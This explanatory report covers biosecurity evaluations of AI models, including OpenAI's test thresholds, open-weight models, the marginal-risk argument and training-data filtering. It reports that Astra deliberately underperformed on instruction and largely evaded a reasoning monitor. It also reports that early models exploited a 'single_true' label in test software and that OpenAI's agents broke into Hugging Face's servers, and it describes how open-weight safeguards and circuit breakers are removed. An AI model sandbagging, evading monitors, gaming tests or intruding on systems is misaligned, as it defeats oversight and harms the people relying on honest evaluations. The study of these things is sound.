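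OpenAI's virus-shell test uses data from Dyno Therapeutics, as Anthropic's does, but OpenAI scores models by the rank correlation between predicted and measured results. Its last three main models have scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528. The models may have stopped improving at this task, or errors in the laboratory measurements may limit how high any model can score. If measurement errors are the limit, the threshold of 0.600 could be impossible to reach, and missing it would be weak evidence of what a model can do.

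The evolution test measures how much probability a model gave to the mutations that later appeared:

score = −log(probability given to the observed mutation)

If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, the threshold of 9.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000. The version of Astra that does not refuse scored 12.58, or about 1 in 290,000. To reach the threshold, it would have to assign the right mutations roughly 24 times as much probability.

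Astra is far from three of the four thresholds, but it is unclear what reaching one would mean. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says that those for the three new tests were difficult to set. It drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 on SHP2 could help an expert create a new threat, or that a model scoring 0.40 could not.

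Low scores are also evidence of low ability only if the model is trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 WMDP questions, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. They do not show that Astra deliberately underperformed on the biology tests.

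### What retiring a test changes

Both of the older Critical tests that OpenAI is retiring had plenty of room for higher scores. In one, the model had to find the protein that binds to a target among five similar candidates. The threshold was 30%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%. Picking one candidate at random each time would score 20% on average, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it answered more than what it knows. The models were not supposed to know that exactly one candidate was right, and Astra may have named none or several. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true".

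In the other test, models designed DNA sequences to attach to certain proteins, and had to beat a free design program in 90% of comparisons. Astra won 11.3%. But another program judged the designs, and nobody made them in a laboratory. OpenAI feared that a rising score might come from models learning to copy the judging program's mistakes.

On both of the High tests that OpenAI may drop, the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench, the best GPT-5.6 score was lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI suggested that the tests might be saturated and the differences noise, in which case the tests can no longer separate its models. This is plausible for the Gryphon set, which has only 60 questions, so two scores at this level can differ by about 12 points by chance.

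Dropping such a test prevents readers from treating noise as progress or decline, but nobody can then compare the next model with Astra on that test. Dropping these two would also change the summary of Astra's results from three of four High tests passed to one of two. The one it failed is ProtocolQA, whose marking may be too strict. OpenAI had not dropped the two tests by 30 October, when its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed all four.

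A developer that changes its tests can preserve some comparison between models by running both the old and new tests on at least one model. OpenAI did this with Astra, and also gave two of the new Critical tests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models need to be compared on the same tasks. For example, the overall scores understate Astra's improvement over Sol on ReproBAIT, where a model rebuilds published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. SecureBio reported that Sol recovered 82% of the original performance, and Astra later recovered 83%. But Astra's score came from six tasks, on which Sol recovered only 69%.

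*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes exploratory tests added for OpenAI's November models. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet published, so models cannot have seen them in training, but 21 are too few to distinguish models that are close in ability.

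## Open-weight models and the marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters and access rules work only while people have to use the models through the company. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and retrain it. A RAND team that tested several open-weight models found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models" and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra. Developers who publish such models often argue that similar ones are already available, so one more adds little risk. Much of their evidence comes from tests that no longer distinguish between the leading models.

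### Scores and lag

For its report on Beam, Reflection AI ran four of SecureBio's question sets on 13 open-weight models, including Chinese models from the DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen families. The table compares some of the results with those of the pre-release GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026.

| Test (number of questions) | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Beam | GPT-5.5 |
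|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only (107) | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 50.5% | 52% | |
| Human Pathogen (100) | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 60% | 61% | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology (200) | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 56.2% |
| World Class Biology (96) | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 47.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 has no virology score in the table because SecureBio tested it on the full original test, with images, while Reflection AI used the text-only questions from a revised edition released in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam on those text-only questions.

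The leading open-weight models score far above the expert baseline on all four tests. But the tests are close to saturated, meaning they barely separate the models. By Miller's rule, chance could plausibly produce a gap between two models of 13 or 14 points on the three shorter tests and about 10 points on the Molecular Biology test. None of the gaps between GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model is that large, so the scores cannot show whether Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was behind GPT-5.5, a closed model from April. Only the Molecular Biology test clearly separates Kimi K3 from Beam.

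Kimi K3 seems to have been behind GPT-5.6 Sol, another model from mid-2026, which scored 67.6% on World Class Biology in SecureBio's tests. The gap of nearly 20 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Some of it may come from differences in marking, since SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer and Reflection AI used its own panel of three models as markers.

SecureBio has launched a public dashboard that should make such comparisons easier. It covers more than three years of models from nine developers, and SecureBio runs each test with identical settings. The dashboard also combines the results into a single Bio Capabilities Index.

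The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated the lag across a wider range of subjects by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. The lag appeared closer to two months on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

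CAISI's results show how an easy test can hide a large difference in ability. On the GPQA science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote itself, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI combined all the benchmarks with a simple form of item response theory, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so

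odds for GPT-5.5 / odds for DeepSeek V4 Pro = 3^((1,260 − 800)/200) ≈ 13

On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 points. The gap shrinks to less than 5 points on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, where GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time. A developer who compared the two models only on the easier tasks might conclude they were nearly equal.

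None of the nine benchmarks tests hazardous biology or chemistry, and the lag may differ in those fields. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, according to CAISI (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two governments' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity.

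The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

### The argument and its baseline

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out the marginal-risk argument in 2024. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and sources already make possible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

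1. The risk from a release is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it.
2. Without the release, an attacker could still use search engines, published research and existing models.
3. The new model would give the attacker little more help than those do.
4. Therefore, the release adds little risk.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a single release decision, because withholding one model does not remove those already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the reasoning, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare new models with existing ones. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards they propose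 for such models, and most met none.

The risk without the release is also hard to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that in cybersecurity, researchers can check their estimates against records of real breaches. Biological attacks are so rare and varied that estimates of the baseline risk rely mostly on expert judgement. Developers therefore tend to compare the models' capabilities and assume that similar scores mean similar risks.

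The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends on the baseline. A new model that matches Kimi K3 adds no risk relative to Kimi K3, but it may add a great deal relative to a search engine. OpenAI defines its High level against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a model cannot fall below that level just because its rivals have improved.

A closed model is a misleading baseline if its developer filters and monitors it. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic had banned the accounts and reported them. If these people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably not have seen what they were doing. An open-weight model with the same test score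 as Claude can therefore add risk, because people can get the same knowledge from it without supervision.

SecureBio tested 52 models on BioTIER, a set of prompts that includes some a model should refuse and others it should answer. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts and that no open-weight model came close. In Reflection AI's later tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. The other ten models refused 35.9% or less. Even the higher refusal rates offer little protection against someone prepared to retrain the model.

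### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, a month after it began treating ChatGPT agent as High. Since OpenAI could not control what people did with the models after release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a user could make them. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they trained a version of gpt-oss to do as well as possible on biological tasks and ran four SecureBio tests before and after this training. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

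The altered version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but the researchers concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, but it is not a final finding on the risk. OpenAI also considers threat models and the available safeguards.

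Testing a version deliberately made more dangerous is better than testing only the model as released, because the scores reflect what a capable attacker might get from the model and refusals hide much less of what it can do. But the result is still only an estimate of the worst case, since someone may later find a better way to train the model or give it better tools.

The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss was below a fixed level of danger, so it is not really a marginal-risk argument. It depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, which is open to doubt because o3 had already outscored nearly all of SecureBio's virologists. The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen is a marginal-risk argument, but it would have been equally valid if gpt-oss and those three models had all been dangerous.

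*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites another result from OpenAI's tests, in which the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. The test seems to be Gryphon, which currently has 60 questions. At that length, 1.2 points is less than one question, and the test could not have detected even a fairly large difference between the models.

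Meta used similar reasoning for an open model it built for programming research. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes public tests, private tests of dual-use skills and private tests of tasks closer to weapons work. Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe.

### Beam's "limited" capability

Reflection AI rates Beam as Limited for both biological and chemical weapons. The rating means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open-weight models. A very capable model could receive the same rating if similarly capable models were already public.

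For chemical weapons, Reflection AI relied partly on Beam's score of 62.4% on the WMDP chemistry questions, which it describes as showing "limited WMDP-related capabilities". GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77%. The gap of about 15 points between Beam and Kimi K3 is much larger than chance would explain, so the score supports the claim that Beam adds little chemical knowledge to what is already available.

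The score does not show that Beam's knowledge is limited in absolute terms. After correction for guessing, 62.4% corresponds to knowing half of the answers, and Shanghai AI Lab's expert baseline for these questions is only 43.3%. Reflection AI says that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". But WMDP deliberately excludes sensitive material, so a model that scored 100% would also fit that description.

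A newer chemistry test may be more informative. In October 2026, Scale AI introduced DualChem, a set of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry that it developed with CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Roughly 30 models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored around 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI is keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

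In biology, Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against a rubric, and nobody did any laboratory work. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

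Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because no group worked without a model. It is also too small to show that success with Beam is rare. If a quarter of all novices could write a plan that scores above zero with Beam's help, a group of ten would include at most one such person about 24% of the time. One participant's score of 56 is arguably the most important result, since a single capable user may be enough to cause harm.

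### Small differences that add up

The third premise, that the new model gives an attacker little extra help, is easiest to defend with a poor test. On the 100-question Human Pathogen test, a new model could score 9 points higher than the best existing one, and its developer could still truthfully report no significant difference. This holds even if the two models tend to miss the same questions, which narrows the margin that chance could explain to just under 10 points.

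A better standard is whether the test can rule out an increase large enough to matter. If two models have equal scores near 60% and their answers are assumed to have a correlation of 0.5, a developer would need roughly 370 questions to show that the models differ by no more than about 5 points. A longer test would not help if a stronger model could not score higher because the questions were too easy or the answer key had too many errors. The developer would then need a test on which the best closed models clearly beat the open ones, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did on World Class Biology.

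Even when developers measure marginal risk accurately, small increases can add up. If each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a virology test, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, then after eight releases the best available model scores 24 points higher, although every developer correctly reported a small increase. Something similar may already be happening, since open-weight models have been improving several months behind closed ones.

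Developers usually reply that no single one of them could have prevented this. That argument can justify one release, but it works poorly as a rule for all developers because their releases together set next year's baseline. A government or an industry agreement could avoid the problem by requiring every release to be compared with the tools available on a fixed date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests instead that the amount of testing depend on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models at that frontier would go through standard tests, and models beyond it would also need an outside audit and continuous monitoring. This would catch a large jump in capability, but not a gradual rise among models that stay behind the closed frontier.

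*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report that rejects a simple choice between open and closed models, stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication. If a trial in 2027 found that the models of mid-2026 greatly helped novices in a laboratory, Anthropic could tighten its filters the same day, but Z.ai could not do so for copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded. A model can also become more useful after its release as people retrain it or connect it to better software. Test scores alone are therefore not enough for the comparison at release, which has to allow for improvements over the following years.

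### The case for publishing

Open-weight models are very useful for research. O'Brien and colleagues used three of them to find the answer shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions, and researchers need access to a model's parameters to work on removing hazardous knowledge from it. Users can also adapt open-weight models, run them cheaply and keep their own data private.

Defenders sometimes need open-weight models as well. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified some of the investigation as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that open models increase transparency and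 let more people find and fix vulnerabilities.

These benefits are marginal too. If Beam can do little that Kimi K3 cannot, it adds little for attackers, and little for researchers beyond lower running costs. A developer who weighs only the extra risk of a release against the full benefits of open models is making an unfair comparison.

The other main reply is that the evidence of uplift is weak. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than those without them. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path to an attack. She wants obstacles along the whole path, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse and the ability to trace an attack to its source. Most of these would work just as well against someone using an open-weight model. She also points out that people can get around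 the safeguards on closed models.

However, the trial is becoming less useful as a defence of new releases. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If the models' usefulness to novices was limited largely by bad advice, open-weight models that now match or beat the closed models of mid-2025 might help novices more than those models did.

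### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in the main experiment of *Deep Ignorance*, the paper in which they audited WMDP. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

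The researchers first had a language model list key terms from a collection of biology papers related to WMDP. A program then searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. The milder filter treated the main data the same way, but for the final stage a second program judged each flagged document, and only 5.0% of that stage's data was removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

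The filtered models did about as well as chance on the version of WMDP that never shows the answer options together. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The checks also covered school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP, so the experiment does not show how much useful virology the models lost.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. It quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models. But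 each attempt to restore the missing knowledge took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could do much more training.

Filtering did not stop a model from using information that someone gave it, such as the abstract of a relevant paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text when both were used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text with a search tool gains less from the model, since they could read it themselves. A novice may still need help understanding or applying a paper.

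The team also added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping that a model trained on false information would be harder to correct than one that lacked the information. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

It is unclear whether the main result would hold for a model the size of Beam, which has more than 70 times as many parameters. The unfiltered model in the experiment got only about half of the WMDP questions right, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. A test of facts also cannot show whether filtering reduces the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Reflection AI filtered Beam's data mainly for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and plans to filter for specific harms in future models.

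The marginal-risk argument also applies to filtering. An attacker who wants help with biology can use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead of a filtered model, so a filter reduces the risk only if the model would otherwise have been more useful than those two. Reflection AI itself says that Beam was not more useful. A biology filter would have mattered much more for an open-weight model that was clearly ahead of the others.
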